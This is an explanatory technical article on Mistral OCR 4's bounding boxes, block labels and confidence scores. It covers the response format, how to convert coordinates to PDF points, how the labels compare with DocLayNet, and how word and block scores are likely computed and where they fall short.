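# Bounding boxes, block classification and confidence scores in Mistral OCR 4

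## What is Mistral OCR 4, and what did earlier versions return?

Mistral OCR 4 is a model that converts documents into machine-readable text. The French AI company Mistral released it on 23 June 2026 and the current version, 4.1, on 16 July. Besides the text, OCR 4 can return the position of each paragraph, table or picture on the page, a label for its type, and confidence scores for the output.

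Optical character recognition (OCR) converts page images into machine-readable text. A computer stores a scanned contract as a grid of coloured dots, so nobody can search it for a name or copy a sum out of it until a program has worked out which dots form which letters. In its oldest form, OCR produces only a string of characters.

A page has a layout as well as characters. People use position, spacing and type size to see that two columns should be read separately, or to tell whether the number 12 is a price or a page number. A program that reads straight across both columns produces nonsense. Moneypenny (2026) pointed out in *Unlocking Document Understanding with Mistral Document AI in Microsoft Foundry* that older OCR tends to fail at layout, capturing the characters but losing much of their context.

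Every version of Mistral OCR writes its main output in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and tables. Markdown preserves the order and hierarchy of the text but not its position on the page. For example, a program can use the Markdown of a forty-page lease to find the clause about rent, but not to draw a box around that clause on the scanned page.

### The three outputs

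OCR 4 adds the missing positions. It divides each page into blocks, which are regions the model treats as single units, such as a paragraph, a table or a signature. Each block has a bounding box, the upright rectangle around it defined by two corner points, and a block type, one of thirteen fixed labels that include title, table, caption and signature. The model also gives its output confidence scores from 0 to 1, where higher means more certain.

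A sample in Mistral's *Document AI OCR processor*, the current documentation, has all three together. One block on the first page of a machine-learning paper has the type "caption". Its box runs from the point (294, 640) to the point (943, 690), its content is the wording under Figure 1, and the average confidence for that wording is 0.9965. From these few values a program can highlight the caption on the page, keep it apart from the body text and leave it off the list of passages for a person to check. (Whether a score of 0.9965 deserves that much trust is another matter.)

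The boxes surround paragraphs, not individual lines. If the rent appears in the seventh line of a ten-line paragraph, the box surrounds all ten lines. The Next Web's *Mistral OCR 4 targets the enterprise back office* (2026) is wrong to say that software now "knows exactly where each line sits".

### One request and one response

Developers send requests to the model through an API. Each request names the model and supplies a document as a public web address, an uploaded file or the file's contents encoded as text. Mistral accepts PDFs, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, common image formats and many less common formats, such as EPUB, LaTeX and Jupyter notebooks. Each uploaded file can be up to 50 MB and 1,000 pages.

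What comes back is a single object in JSON, a text format for structured data. At the top level it holds a list of pages, the name of the model that did the work and a count of the pages processed. The useful material is inside the list. Each page has a number, starting from zero, and then:

- the Markdown text
- a list of images, each with an identifier and the corners of its box
- a list of tables, if the request asked for tables separately
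- the hyperlinks on the page
- the header and footer, if the request asked for those separately
- the dimensions of the page image.

A program that uses the boxes also needs the page dimensions, because all coordinates refer to pixels of the page image. In Mistral's sample, that image is 1,700 pixels wide and 2,200 high at 200 dots per inch, which is the size of a US Letter sheet (8.5 by 11 inches). A viewer that shows the page at half the image's size has to halve the coordinates too, or the boxes will appear in the wrong place.

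The model returns images in a list separate from the Markdown text, and does the same with tables on request. A placeholder such as "img-0.jpeg" marks where each image belongs in the text, and the program looks up that name in the image list to find the picture and its bounding box.

In another of Mistral's samples, the May 2025 version processed a photograph of a parking permit from the city of Palo Alto. The response contains the permit's text, an empty list of images and the page dimensions. A program can extract the $15.00 total from the text, but the response doesn't include the total's location in the photograph or a score indicating whether the model might have misread a digit.

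OCR 4 adds blocks and confidence scores, but returns them only on request. Setting `include_blocks` to true adds a list of blocks to every page. Setting `confidence_scores_granularity` to "page", "block" or "word" adds confidence scores at that level. Scores per block need both parameters, because these scores are attached to the blocks.

Mistral's own pages are inconsistent about whether every response includes this data. In the launch post, Mistral wrote that every request "always returns" bounding boxes, block types and confidence scores along with the text. In the documentation, both parameters are optional and the two fields can be empty. The launch-day changelog entry likewise makes the blocks depend on the parameter. The documentation is the safer guide because it describes the response field by field.

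The sentence in the launch post comes from a passage about Document AI, Mistral's optional layer for turning OCR output into user-defined fields. Mistral probably meant that developers can get boxes and scores without buying that layer. A developer who takes the sentence literally and sets neither parameter should expect Markdown and no blocks.

Older models accept `include_blocks` without an error but return an empty list. An empty list can therefore mean either that the page was blank or that the request went to an older model.

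### What each version returned

The dates below come from Mistral's *Changelog*.

| Date | Version | New in the response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Mistral OCR (`mistral-ocr-2503`) | Markdown text; boxes around images only |
| 22 May 2025 | OCR 2 (`mistral-ocr-2505`) | Annotations |
| 18 December 2025 | OCR 3 (`mistral-ocr-2512`) | Separate tables, headers and footers; hyperlinks |
| 23 June 2026 | OCR 4.0 (`mistral-ocr-4-0`) | Boxes and labels for all blocks |
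| 16 July 2026 | OCR 4.1 (`mistral-ocr-4-1`) | Confidence scores per block |

Picture extraction was a selling point of the first version. Mistral (2025) described a service that took in images and PDFs and returned text and embedded pictures in their proper order, and noted that the language models in its comparison could not extract the pictures. Position data therefore existed from the start, but only for figures. This makes sense because a service has to locate a figure to cut it out of the page, but can transcribe a paragraph without reporting its position.

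The May 2025 annotations are fields that a language model fills in, not marks on the page. Mistral's *Extract Data from Documents via Annotations*, a worked example for developers, covers two kinds. For a document annotation, the user supplies a form with fields such as language, authors and summary, and the model completes it for the whole document. For a box annotation, the user supplies a form with fields such as chart type and description, and the model completes it for each extracted image.

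With OCR 4, Mistral passes the OCR output to a general language model, `mistral-small-2603`, which fills in the document form, and calls a vision-language model separately for each image that needs annotating. Mistral uses the name Document AI in two ways. In the launch post it covers only these optional extras, but in the overview page *Document AI* it covers the whole family: the OCR processor, annotations and a service for asking questions about a document.

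OCR 3, released in December 2025, dealt with structure that Markdown handles badly. Markdown tables cannot express a cell that spans two columns, but HTML tables can, so Mistral (2025) used HTML to rebuild tables with merged cells and several levels of column headings. By default, the model treats headers and footers as part of the main text. In Mistral's sample paper, for example, the line "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2022" appears at the top of the Markdown for page after page. Two new parameters can move such lines into separate fields.

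This was a step towards labelling, because the response now identified tables, headers and footers, but it did not record where they were on the page. In the OCR 3 sample, each separate table has an identifier, its content and its format but no coordinates, while each image has four coordinates.

OCR 4.0 extended bounding boxes from images to everything on the page and increased the kinds of element it labels from a few to thirteen. Mistral called bounding boxes its most-requested capability. Mistral also promised in the launch post that downstream systems would get the model's confidence "in each region", but at launch the scores came only per page and per word. Users who wanted a score for a table had to calculate it from the word scores. Version 4.1 added scores for each block three weeks later.

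### When confidence scores first appeared

Confidence scores themselves almost certainly predate OCR 4, though much of the material about it presents them as new. The Next Web listed them as one of the model's three new features, and Mistral dated the ability to view results with confidence scores to "the release of OCR 4".

The best evidence that Mistral's API offered confidence scores before OCR 4 is a question on Microsoft's help forum, *Azure Mistral OCR API does not support confidence_scores_granularity parameter*. A developer, Vu Thi Mai Linh (2026), posted it on 14 May 2026, forty days before the launch, when OCR 3 was still the newest model. The developer had requested word-level scores from the version of Mistral's OCR that Microsoft offers through its cloud service, Azure, expecting it to behave like Mistral's own API, and had received an error message rejecting the parameter. Four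 days later, a Microsoft moderator, Manas Mohanty, replied that Mistral's own API supported the parameter, at word and page level, but Azure's version did not.

Mistral's changelog and documentation fit this. In the changelog, Mistral introduced `include_blocks` on 23 June and listed nothing about confidence. On 16 July, it added the "block" setting to a parameter that it described as if readers already knew it. In the documentation, Mistral restricts blocks to OCR 4 or newer, and separate tables, headers and footers to OCR 3 or newer, but gives no such limit for confidence scores. The sentence in the worked example introduces a display that colours each word by its score, and Mistral may simply have added that display when OCR 4 came out.

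Confidence scores predate OCR 4, but it is harder to tell by how much. Microsoft's model card for OCR 4.0, *mistral-ocr-4-0*, lists confidence scores and image bounding boxes as "Q1 improvements" that the new version builds on. The card doesn't give a year, but it probably means the first quarter of 2026, since the model came out that June. Parts of the card read like a product team's internal notes (it calls paragraph-level boxes "table stakes" for the enterprise market), which is some reason to trust its chronology.

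However, image boxes already existed in May 2025, when box annotations depended on them. Perhaps they improved in early 2026, or perhaps the card is loosely worded.

Confidence scores existed by mid-May 2026 and probably dated from the first quarter of that year. Mistral has published nothing that gives the exact date, and its changelog has no entry for the introduction of the confidence-score parameter. Microsoft's earlier pages don't help date the scores because Azure was still rejecting the parameter in May, so Microsoft had no reason to advertise it. Neither Moneypenny, writing in February 2026, nor the model card for *mistral-document-ai-2512*, Microsoft's OCR 3 generation model, mentions the scores.

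### What Mistral has disclosed about the model

Mistral has disclosed very little about OCR 4, which it calls "a small, focused model" that runs in a single container, or self-contained software package. Enterprise customers can run this container on their own machines and keep their documents in-house. Mistral also claims support for 170 languages in ten groups, though in the documentation it makes the narrower claim of strong performance in more than 40.

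Mistral has not specified what OCR 4 is small compared with. It described the first version as lighter than most models in its category and OCR 3 as much smaller than most competitors, again without a figure. Microsoft lists a context window of 128k tokens (word fragments) for OCR 4.0, which is how much the model can take in at once, and an output limit of 4,096 tokens. Microsoft's card for the OCR 3 generation lists the same two limits, so we can't use them to tell what changed.

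Mistral has not published the model's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether one network produces the text, boxes and labels in a single pass, or whether one component finds the blocks and another transcribes them. The difference matters for predicting errors, because in a two-stage system a badly placed box can cut off words before transcription. Without knowing the design, users have to learn how the model fails by running documents through it and comparing the results with the pages. Mistral recommends that customers test it on their own documents.

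## How does the model locate and label each block?

The developers of some similar systems have published how their models find the blocks on a page. The parser in *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) first lists the regions in a reduced copy of the page image, giving each a box and a category, then cuts out each region and transcribes it. The open-source converter Docling uses an object detector, the type of model that finds cars and pedestrians in street photographs. Livathinos, Auer and colleagues (2025) trained several such detectors on 150,000 pages that already had labelled boxes, as described in *Advanced Layout Analysis Models for Docling*.

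Whatever method OCR 4 uses, Mistral does document what comes out.

### The fields of a block

When a developer sets `include_blocks` to true, each page in the response has a list called `blocks`. Every block on it has six fields. One is `type`, which holds the label. Four give the corners of the bounding box: `top_left_x`, `top_left_y`, `bottom_right_x` and `bottom_right_y`. The sixth, `content`, holds the text inside the box. (Version 4.1 can add confidence scores, including one for the label.)

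The text in `content` can differ slightly from the page's Markdown. In Mistral's sample, a list keeps its dashes and an equation keeps its LaTeX code, but the title loses its "#" heading marker. Mistral documents no character positions for blocks, so a program has to find a block in the Markdown by comparing the text and allowing for such differences. Mistral does give a position for every word when the request asks for word-level scores.

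Blocks have no identifiers. A developer who wants to refer to one in a database has to record the page number and the block's position in the list, such as page 0, block 2. That reference can break if a newer model reprocesses the document and divides the page differently.

Images and tables have an extra field. An image block has an `image_id` that matches its entry in the page's list of images, and its `content` is an empty string. (The entry includes the picture itself only if the request asked for it.)

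A table block has a `table_id` only if the user requested that tables be returned separately. A program can use this identifier to find a table's block and read the table's position there. In OCR 3, separate tables had no coordinates.

### Pixels, points and fractions

The coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the page image, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downwards. Albert API's *OCR*, the documentation of a French government service that passes documents to Mistral's OCR, describes the page's width and height as the dimensions, in pixels, of a "screenshot image" of the page.

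Noqta's *Mistral OCR 4* (2026), a tutorial published two days after the launch, describes the coordinates as "pixel coordinates" in one section and "normalized relative to page dimensions" in another. The second description is wrong, because normalized coordinates are fractions of the page's width and height and can't exceed 1, but the title in Mistral's sample ends at x = 1460. The tutorial's code also reads two fields, `bounding_box` and `text`, that are not in Mistral's documentation, so developers who copy it will probably get an error.

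Fractions are still useful for drawing boxes in a viewer, because they stay the same at any display size. Dividing x by the width of the page image and y by its height gives these fractions. The sample title starts at 240/1700, or 14% of the way across the page.

Drawing a box in the PDF file itself takes more work. In a PDF, according to Adobe's *Coordinate Systems*, positions start at the lower left corner, y grows upwards, and one unit is 1/72 of an inch. Printers call this unit a point. The conversion from pixels is:

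- PDF x = x · 72 / dpi
- PDF y = (height − y) · 72 / dpi

The height and the resolution (dpi) come from the page dimensions in the response.

The sample title's box runs from (240, 180) to (1460, 260) on a page image of 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. At 200 dpi, each pixel is 72/200 = 0.36 points, so the left edge is at 240 · 0.36 = 86.4 and the right edge at 1460 · 0.36 = 525.6. Measured from the bottom of the page, the top edge is at (2200 − 180) · 0.36 = 727.2 and the bottom edge at (2200 − 260) · 0.36 = 698.4. The vertical coordinates are easy to get backwards because the top edge now has the larger number. PDF software usually expects the lower left corner first, so the box becomes (86.4, 698.4) to (525.6, 727.2).

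*PDF Coordinate System*, a guide to the LEADTOOLS imaging software, gives an example of the reverse conversion, from PDF coordinates to pixels. At 150 dpi, a page 936 points high becomes an image 1,950 pixels high, and the point (288, 432) lands on pixel (600, 1050). The formulas above convert that pixel back to (288, 432).

Developers should read the resolution from each page instead of assuming 200 dpi. A sample response in *OCR*, Opper's documentation of a gateway to several OCR models, shows a page from Mistral's model that measures 612 by 792 and has no dpi value. Those are the dimensions of a US Letter sheet in points, so one pixel probably equals one point. If the dpi is missing, a program can calculate a position in points by multiplying its fraction of the page by the page's size in points.

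For photographs, the resolution doesn't correspond to any real size. Mistral's picture of the Palo Alto parking permit is 1,806 by 3,210 pixels and nominally 200 dpi, which would make it nine inches wide and sixteen high. Pixel or fractional coordinates are enough for processing photographs.

The simple formulas fail on cropped pages. A PDF page can have a crop box, a rectangle inside the full sheet that limits what viewers show. *Coordinate Systems*, from the documentation of the PDF programming library MuPDF, notes that the corner of the page may then not be at (0, 0). If the page image shows only the cropped area, the program has to add the coordinates of the crop box's lower left corner to the results.

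Mistral doesn't document which area of a page it turns into an image, but the page dimensions usually show which one it used. For example, suppose a Letter page has been cropped by half an inch on every side. At 200 dpi, an image of the area left after cropping measures 1,500 by 2,000 pixels, while one of the full sheet measures 1,700 by 2,200.

Rotated pages cause a similar problem. A PDF page can have a rotation setting, which Microsoft's developer documentation describes as clockwise and in multiples of 90 degrees. This setting turns the page on screen but doesn't change the file's coordinates. If the setting is 90 degrees and the image shows the rotated page, x and y swap, so PDF x is y · 72 / dpi and PDF y is x · 72 / dpi, with no subtraction. The dimensions again help identify the rotation, because a portrait sheet becomes a landscape image.

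A library such as MuPDF can handle much of the coordinate conversion. Its coordinates start at the top left, like Mistral's, and already account for page rotation. If the page is uncropped and its image has the same rotation, multiplying Mistral's coordinates by 72/dpi converts them to MuPDF's.

### The thirteen block types

Mistral defines each type in a single line of its documentation. The right-hand column gives typical uses.

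| Type | What it covers | What the label is good for |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | A paragraph of body text | Selecting the main text for search, quotation or translation |
| `title` | A document title or section heading | Dividing a document into sections |
| `list` | A bulleted or numbered list | Keeping steps or conditions together |
| `table` | A table | Sending figures to a spreadsheet |
| `image` | A picture of any kind | Cutting out a figure or having a vision model describe it |
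| `equation` | A mathematical formula | Displaying it properly and keeping it out of translation |
| `caption` | The text that goes with a figure or table | Finding a figure by its description |
| `code` | A block of program code | Preserving line breaks and indentation |
| `references` | A bibliography | Collecting citations, or leaving them out of search |
| `aside_text` | A sidebar, callout or marginal note | Keeping it from interrupting the main text |
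| `header` | A page header | Dropping lines that repeat on every page |
| `footer` | A page footer | Dropping repeated notices at the foot of the page |
| `signature` | A signature region | Finding where someone has signed |

Microsoft's model card lists a "paragraph" type, but the value in Mistral's API is `text`, so a program that filters for "paragraph" will find nothing.

The `title` label covers everything from the name of a book to its smallest subheading. Heading levels appear only in the Markdown, as the number of "#" marks. In OCR 3's output for the sample paper, the paper's title has one mark, "1 Introduction" has two and "Abstract" has six. By Mistral's definition, all three would be `title` blocks in OCR 4. To recover an outline, a program has to find each heading in the Markdown and count the marks. (An abstract isn't six levels deep in a paper, so even the marks need some care.)

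The `image` label is just as broad. It covers bar charts, company logos and photographs of damaged cars, so a program that uses only the charts has to separate them some other way.

For a `signature` block, `content` holds the signer's name if the model can read it and an empty string if it can't. A program that checks whether a contract has been signed should therefore look for a block with the type `signature`, even if its `content` is empty. Microsoft suggests this kind of true-or-false check.

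However, Mistral's definition covers a signature *region*, so a blank line above the words "Authorised signature" could arguably count as one. If the model labels it that way, an unsigned form and an illegible signature would both produce a `signature` block with no content. Mistral doesn't address this case, so it would help to test some unsigned forms before automating the check.

### How the list compares with DocLayNet

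*DocLayNet* (Pfitzmann, Auer and colleagues, 2022) is one of the best-known public datasets for training layout models. It contains 80,863 pages on which people drew boxes and gave each box one of eleven labels.

Nine of Mistral's types correspond to ten of DocLayNet's, because DocLayNet separates titles from section headings. Mistral also has `code`, `references`, `aside_text` and `signature`, which DocLayNet lacks. DocLayNet's eleventh label, for footnotes, has no Mistral equivalent. OCR 4 might label a footnote `footer`, `text` or `aside_text`, so a lawyer who relies on footnotes will want to check which it uses.

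The two schemes also divide lists differently. In DocLayNet every list item has its own box, while in Mistral's definition and sample, a whole list is one block. If a contract has twenty numbered conditions in one list, OCR 4 would put a single box around all twenty, with no separate box for the seventh.

Pfitzmann and colleagues wanted labels that a person could recognise from a single page. They also avoided labels that depend on what the text says, such as "author". Mistral's `references` type fits these criteria poorly. The second page of a long bibliography has no heading and looks much like any other list with indented lines, so it has to be identified from its wording. Such pages are a likely source of labelling errors.

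Even people find it hard to draw boxes consistently. In early trials, one annotator would draw a single box around a figure with several panels, while another would box each panel. Pfitzmann and colleagues eventually wrote a guideline of more than 100 pages, and the forty annotators had to pass two levels of exams before they started. They still agreed with each other least on titles. Mistral merges titles and section headings, which removes one source of disagreement.

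Mistral may well have a long guideline of its own, but its public definitions don't settle such cases. DocLayNet's rule is to put connected panels in one box. OCR 3 seems to have split them. Its Markdown for the second page of the sample paper has two pictures with the caption of Figure 1 between them, and that caption describes a left and a right panel. Users will have to test whether OCR 4 does the same.

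### Reading order

Mistral returns the blocks in reading order, so on a two-column page, all the blocks in the left column come before those in the right. A program that sorts the blocks by their y coordinates instead will jump back and forth between the columns. A program can avoid this by keeping the order of the list and using the coordinates only for position.

A program also has to use the order of the blocks to divide the document into sections, because no field assigns a paragraph to a section. It treats everything between one `title` block and the next as a section. If the model puts a block after the wrong `title` block, the block ends up in the wrong section.

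Some blocks have no natural place in the sequence. A sidebar can come before or after the paragraph beside it, and a figure at the top of a page may belong to a sentence at the bottom. In Mistral's sample, the picture and its caption come between the title and the first paragraph, as they do on the page.

Paragraphs that continue elsewhere are harder to box. If a paragraph starts at the foot of the left column and ends at the top of the right, one upright rectangle around it would cover most of the page. Two rectangles would split the paragraph, perhaps mid-word. Mistral's launch post mentions "certifi-cates", split across a column boundary, as the kind of case that causes problems for benchmarks. Mistral doesn't document which approach OCR 4 uses.

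Each page has its own list of blocks, so a paragraph that runs over a page break becomes two blocks, and no field marks them as parts of one paragraph. *Read, Parse, Describe* (2026), a benchmark of scientific documents with 23 labels, has a separate label for paragraph fragments, which a program could use as a signal to look for the other half.

### How to measure overlap between boxes

Researchers compare two boxes by their intersection over union, which is the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

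Mistral's sample contains two overlapping boxes. The title's box is 1,220 pixels wide and 80 high, an area of 97,600. The image's box runs from (294, 222) to (943, 635), so it is 649 wide and 413 high, an area of 268,037. The boxes overlap in a strip 649 wide and 38 high, from y = 222 to y = 260, with an area of 24,662. The union is 97,600 + 268,037 − 24,662 = 340,975, and the intersection over union is 24,662/340,975, or about 0.07.

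The strip makes up a quarter of the title's box, even though the intersection over union is small. This measure stays low whenever one box is much larger than the other. A program should detect overlapping blocks by dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller box.

The overlap is no evidence of a fault in OCR 4, because Mistral almost certainly put the sample together by hand:

- The image's box has exactly the coordinates that OCR 3 returned for a picture on the *second* page of the paper. OCR 3 found no picture on the first.
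- Apart from the image and its caption, every box has coordinates in round tens.
- The sample contains a list about benchmark prompts that is missing from OCR 3's text of the first page.
- The response gives the file's size as 102,400 bytes, or exactly 100 kilobytes. For the same web address, the OCR 3 response gives about 3 million.

The sample is a good guide to the format and no guide at all to how precisely the model places its boxes.

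To test precision, researchers measure how much a model's box overlaps a reference box and count it as correct if the overlap reaches a threshold. *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the document-processing company Extend AI, requires at least 0.5. Livathinos and colleagues also report results at 0.75 and 0.95.

The same placement error lowers the score of a thin box more than that of a tall one. If a model placed the sample title 20 pixels (a tenth of an inch) too low, the predicted and correct boxes would share 60 pixels of height out of a combined 100 and score 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.75. The sample's main paragraph is 380 pixels high, so the same error there would give 360/400, or 0.9.

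A box with a serious error can still score high. One that cuts off the last line of a ten-line paragraph also scores 0.9, but if someone used it to black out the paragraph, the last line would remain visible.

### What the format leaves out

Blocks are the smallest units with bounding boxes in OCR 4. Words have confidence scores and a position in the Markdown but no coordinates, so a program can tell that a surname has a low confidence score but not where it is on the page. Table cells have no boxes either, so the most precise location OCR 4 can give for a figure in row 30 of a price list is a rectangle around the whole table. Other services provide more detail. For example, AWS documents separate blocks for table cells and checkboxes in its OCR service.

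All boxes are upright, which suits clean PDFs better than crooked scans. If a paragraph six inches wide and one inch high is scanned three degrees askew, an upright box has to be about 1.3 inches high to contain it, and the extra space will often include parts of the paragraphs above and below. Pfitzmann and colleagues left scans out of DocLayNet wherever they could for this reason. Microsoft says that OCR 4 handles skew much better, but this claim is about reading the page, and the format still has no field for an angle. *MinerU2.5-Pro* at least attaches a rotation flag to each box.

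OCR 4 returns a caption and its figure or table as separate blocks, with no field connecting them. DocLayNet's guideline requires exactly one picture or table for every caption, but a program using OCR 4's output has to pair them by position. This is easy in Mistral's sample, where the caption starts five pixels below the image and has the same left and right edges, but harder when one caption covers two pictures or sits halfway between a table and a chart.

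Forms are probably the most serious omission. None of the thirteen types covers a form field, a checkbox or a pair such as "Date of birth" and the date beside it. Joshi and colleagues use only nine labels, but one is for such pairs. Docling's seventeen labels include forms, key-value regions, and ticked and unticked checkboxes.

Elements that have no label of their own tend to get the label of another type. DocLayNet has no label for forms, and when Livathinos and colleagues prepared its pages for training, they found forms marked as tables, and other elements with no box. OCR 4 may likewise return a form as a table, a list or a series of paragraphs. The model may well read the form correctly, and Microsoft advertises better detection of boxes, labels and handwritten entries. But a program still has to work out from the text whether someone ticked "Yes" or "No".

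Mistral lists form filling as one of the tasks this structure makes possible for AI agents. To fill in a form, an agent needs to know where the empty fields are, but OCR 4 has no block type for them. The agent could find the block containing "Date of birth" and guess that the date goes to the right of it, or perhaps below.

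## What do the confidence scores measure?

A developer can set `confidence_scores_granularity` to one of three values to get scores that indicate how likely a box, its label or the text inside is to be wrong. Each value adds different scores to the response.

| Setting | Scores for the page | Further scores |
|---|---|---|
| `"page"` | Average and minimum | None |
| `"block"` | Average and minimum | For each block, an average and a minimum for the content and one score for the block type |
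| `"word"` | Average and minimum | One score for each word |

A request takes only one of these values, so no single response has both block scores and word scores. Getting both requires sending the document twice and paying twice. Combining "word" with `include_blocks` is cheaper. The blocks then come back without scores, but a program can calculate an average and a minimum for each block from the scores of the words inside it. It can't calculate the score for the block type, which only the "block" setting provides.

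### What counts as a word

With "word", each page has a list called `word_confidence_scores`. Every entry has the word's `text`, its `confidence` and a `start_index`, which is the position of its first character in the page's Markdown, counting from zero. The page in Mistral's sample consists of the heading "Mistral OCR" and the line "Extracting text with confidence." Its list has eight entries:

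| `text` | `start_index` | `confidence` |
|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | 0.9999 |
| space + Mistral | 1 | 0.9998 |
| space + OCR | 9 | 0.9991 |
| two line breaks | 13 | 0.9996 |
| Extracting | 15 | 0.9987 |
| space + text | 25 | 0.9823 |
| space + with | 30 | 0.9945 |
| space + confidence. | 35 | 0.9976 |

Six of these entries are ordinary words, and the other two are the heading mark and the gap between the heading and the paragraph. Each space is grouped with the word after it, and the full stop with the word before it, so every entry starts where the previous one ended. Together, the entries cover all 47 characters of the Markdown.

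A low score on a line break indicates uncertainty about layout, such as whether a new paragraph begins there, and the letters around it may all be correct. A program that checks for misread text can skip entries that contain no letter or digit, but it would also skip a lone minus sign in a column of figures.

If the user chooses to receive tables separately, each table has its own list of word scores. Mistral doesn't say where `start_index` counts from in that list, but it presumably counts from the start of the table's content.

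### Scores for blocks

With "block", each block has `average_content_confidence_score`, `minimum_content_confidence_score` and `block_type_confidence_score`. The first two cover the text and the third covers the label.

Mistral defines the minimum as the lowest score "in the extracted block content" but doesn't say whether it compares words or smaller pieces of text. Extend, a rival service, states in *OCR word confidence on parse chunk and block metadata* that both its average and its minimum are per word. To find out what OCR 4 does, a developer could send the same page twice, once with each setting, and check whether a block's minimum equals the lowest score among its words.

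Content scores can be null for blocks without text. In Mistral's sample, the image block has a type score of 0.9998, but both its content scores are null. An illegible signature also has empty content, so its content scores may well be null too. A program that flags only low numbers would then miss the signature, even though a person should check it.

The equation, list and footer in the same sample have no scores, although scores were requested. Mistral probably shortened the sample, but it's safer to write code that can handle a missing score.

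Wrong field names can cause worse errors. The code in Noqta's tutorial reads the page score from a field named `overall`, which Mistral doesn't document, and uses 1.0 if the field is missing. If the code runs at all, it gives every page a perfect score.

### Why the minimum matters

Suppose an invoice page has 401 words, of which 400 score 0.99 and one, the invoice total, scores 0.40. The average is (400 · 0.99 + 0.40)/401, or 0.989, compared with 0.990 without the total. The low score barely lowers the average, but it brings the minimum down to 0.40.

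A weakness of the minimum is that it tends to fall as pages get longer. Suppose one word in a thousand, at random, scores below 0.5. The chance of finding at least one such word is then 4% on a 40-word receipt, 33% on a 400-word page and 63% on a dense 1,000-word page. The model reads all three equally well, but a rule based on the minimum would send the dense page to a reviewer far more often.

The converter Docling bases one of its summary grades on the 5th percentile, the value that the lowest 5% of scores fall below. This is steadier than a minimum, but it can stay high when a single word has a low score. On the 401-word page, the 5th percentile of the word scores would still be 0.99, because about twenty words would need low scores to bring it down. OCR 4 doesn't return percentiles, but a program can calculate them from the word scores.

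The average in Mistral's eight-entry sample doesn't match the word scores. They add up to 7.9715, which gives a mean of 0.9964, but the sample lists 0.9946 as the average. Leaving out the heading mark and the line breaks gives 0.9953, and weighting each entry by its length gives 0.9965, so neither explains the difference.

Most likely, someone swapped the last two digits. The sample can't be real output, because the request sends a machine-learning paper and the response contains two lines about Mistral OCR. Mistral hasn't published a formula for the average, though, so it may use some other rule. A developer can test this by requesting word scores for a real page and comparing their mean with the average in the response.

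### How models usually produce such scores

Mistral hasn't published how it calculates the score for a single word either. In most models that generate text, a suitable number is available as a by-product. These models write one token at a time, and at each step they compute a raw score for every token in their vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If s(v) is the raw score of token v, the probability of the chosen token y is

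p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

OCR 4 probably generates text in this way. Microsoft gives the model's output limit in tokens, and spaces in Mistral's sample are attached to the words that follow them, as is common with language models.

A word often consists of several tokens, so a model's developers need a rule for combining their probabilities. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) lists the mean, minimum, maximum and product as options in speech recognition, which has the same problem. The choice can change the result a great deal. If a model reads the invoice number 48213 one digit at a time and gives a probability of 0.55 to the 2, which looks rather like a 7, and 0.99 to each of the other digits, the mean is 0.90, the minimum 0.55, the maximum 0.99 and the product 0.53.

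| Rule | Calculation | Score for 48213 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.99⁴ · 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the five | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of the product | 0.88 |
| Mean | (4 · 0.99 + 0.55)/5 | 0.90 |
| First token only | First of the five | 0.99 |

The product has the clearest meaning. Each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so their product is the model's probability for the entire number. But the product shrinks as words get longer. Twenty tokens at 0.99 each give 0.82. Jia and Van hamme use the mean, which corrects for length. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) gives a reason to use the minimum, which is that a word with one doubtful token should perhaps count as doubtful.

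The rule for combining token probabilities hardly matters for very short strings. *Native Association* (2026) uses the geometric mean for the numbers on players' shirts, which are only one or two tokens long, so the result is close to the probability of a single token.

The choice of scoring rule matters more for long numbers. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for scoring a field from its tokens, using index pages from land registers in Bangladesh. It gave each page the score of its lowest-scoring field. It then measured how often a correct page scored higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The product of the token scores gave 94.9%, the minimum 94.6% and the mean 92.7%. The first token's score alone gave 52.5%, because the misread digit often comes later in the number.

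Munim and colleagues also found that long text rarely passes a test based on the minimum token confidence. The model transcribed about 31% of the owners' details exactly right, but every token reached a confidence of 0.99 in only 0.6% of cases.

The invoice number above would score 0.53 if OCR 4 uses the product, but 0.90 if it uses the mean, in which case the error could easily go unreviewed. Until Mistral publishes its rule, users can't assume that a cut-off from another service will work the same way.

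OCR 4 may also use something other than raw token probabilities. Jia and Van hamme trained a small separate network to predict from the recogniser's scores whether each word was correct. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tried this with two models, and one of them gave a usable answer to only one of five pilot questions. OCR 4 almost certainly doesn't use this method, since it gives even line breaks a score with four decimal places.

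### Legible or merely predictable

A token's probability depends on both the page image and the text the model has already written. After "Yours", a model may give "sincerely" a high probability even if the word on the page is a smudge. A high score can therefore mean that the word was legible or that the preceding text made it predictable.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tried to separate the two by comparing each token's probability with and without the image, on printed editions of Ancient Greek. They looked at errors in which a model had replaced a whole word with another plausible one. In olmOCR-2-7B, these errors depended less on the image than ordinary confusions between similar characters did. In Qwen3-VL-8B it was the other way round. Mistral hasn't published a comparison of this kind, so how much OCR 4's scores owe to guessing is unknown.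 (Whether they match real error rates is a separate question, for the next section.)

The block type score has a similar limit. OCR 4 must choose one of thirteen labels, and the score presumably reflects how well the chosen label fits compared with the other twelve. Forms have no label of their own, so if `table` fits a form much better than the other labels do, the score could be very high even though the region isn't a table.

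### What no score covers

Every score belongs to something in the output, so text the model skipped has no score. Jia and Van hamme had to leave skipped words out of their experiments for this reason. If OCR 4 had skipped the doubtful word on the 401-word page, the average would have risen slightly to 0.99 and the minimum would have risen from 0.40 to 0.99, making the page look more reliable even though its most important word was missing.

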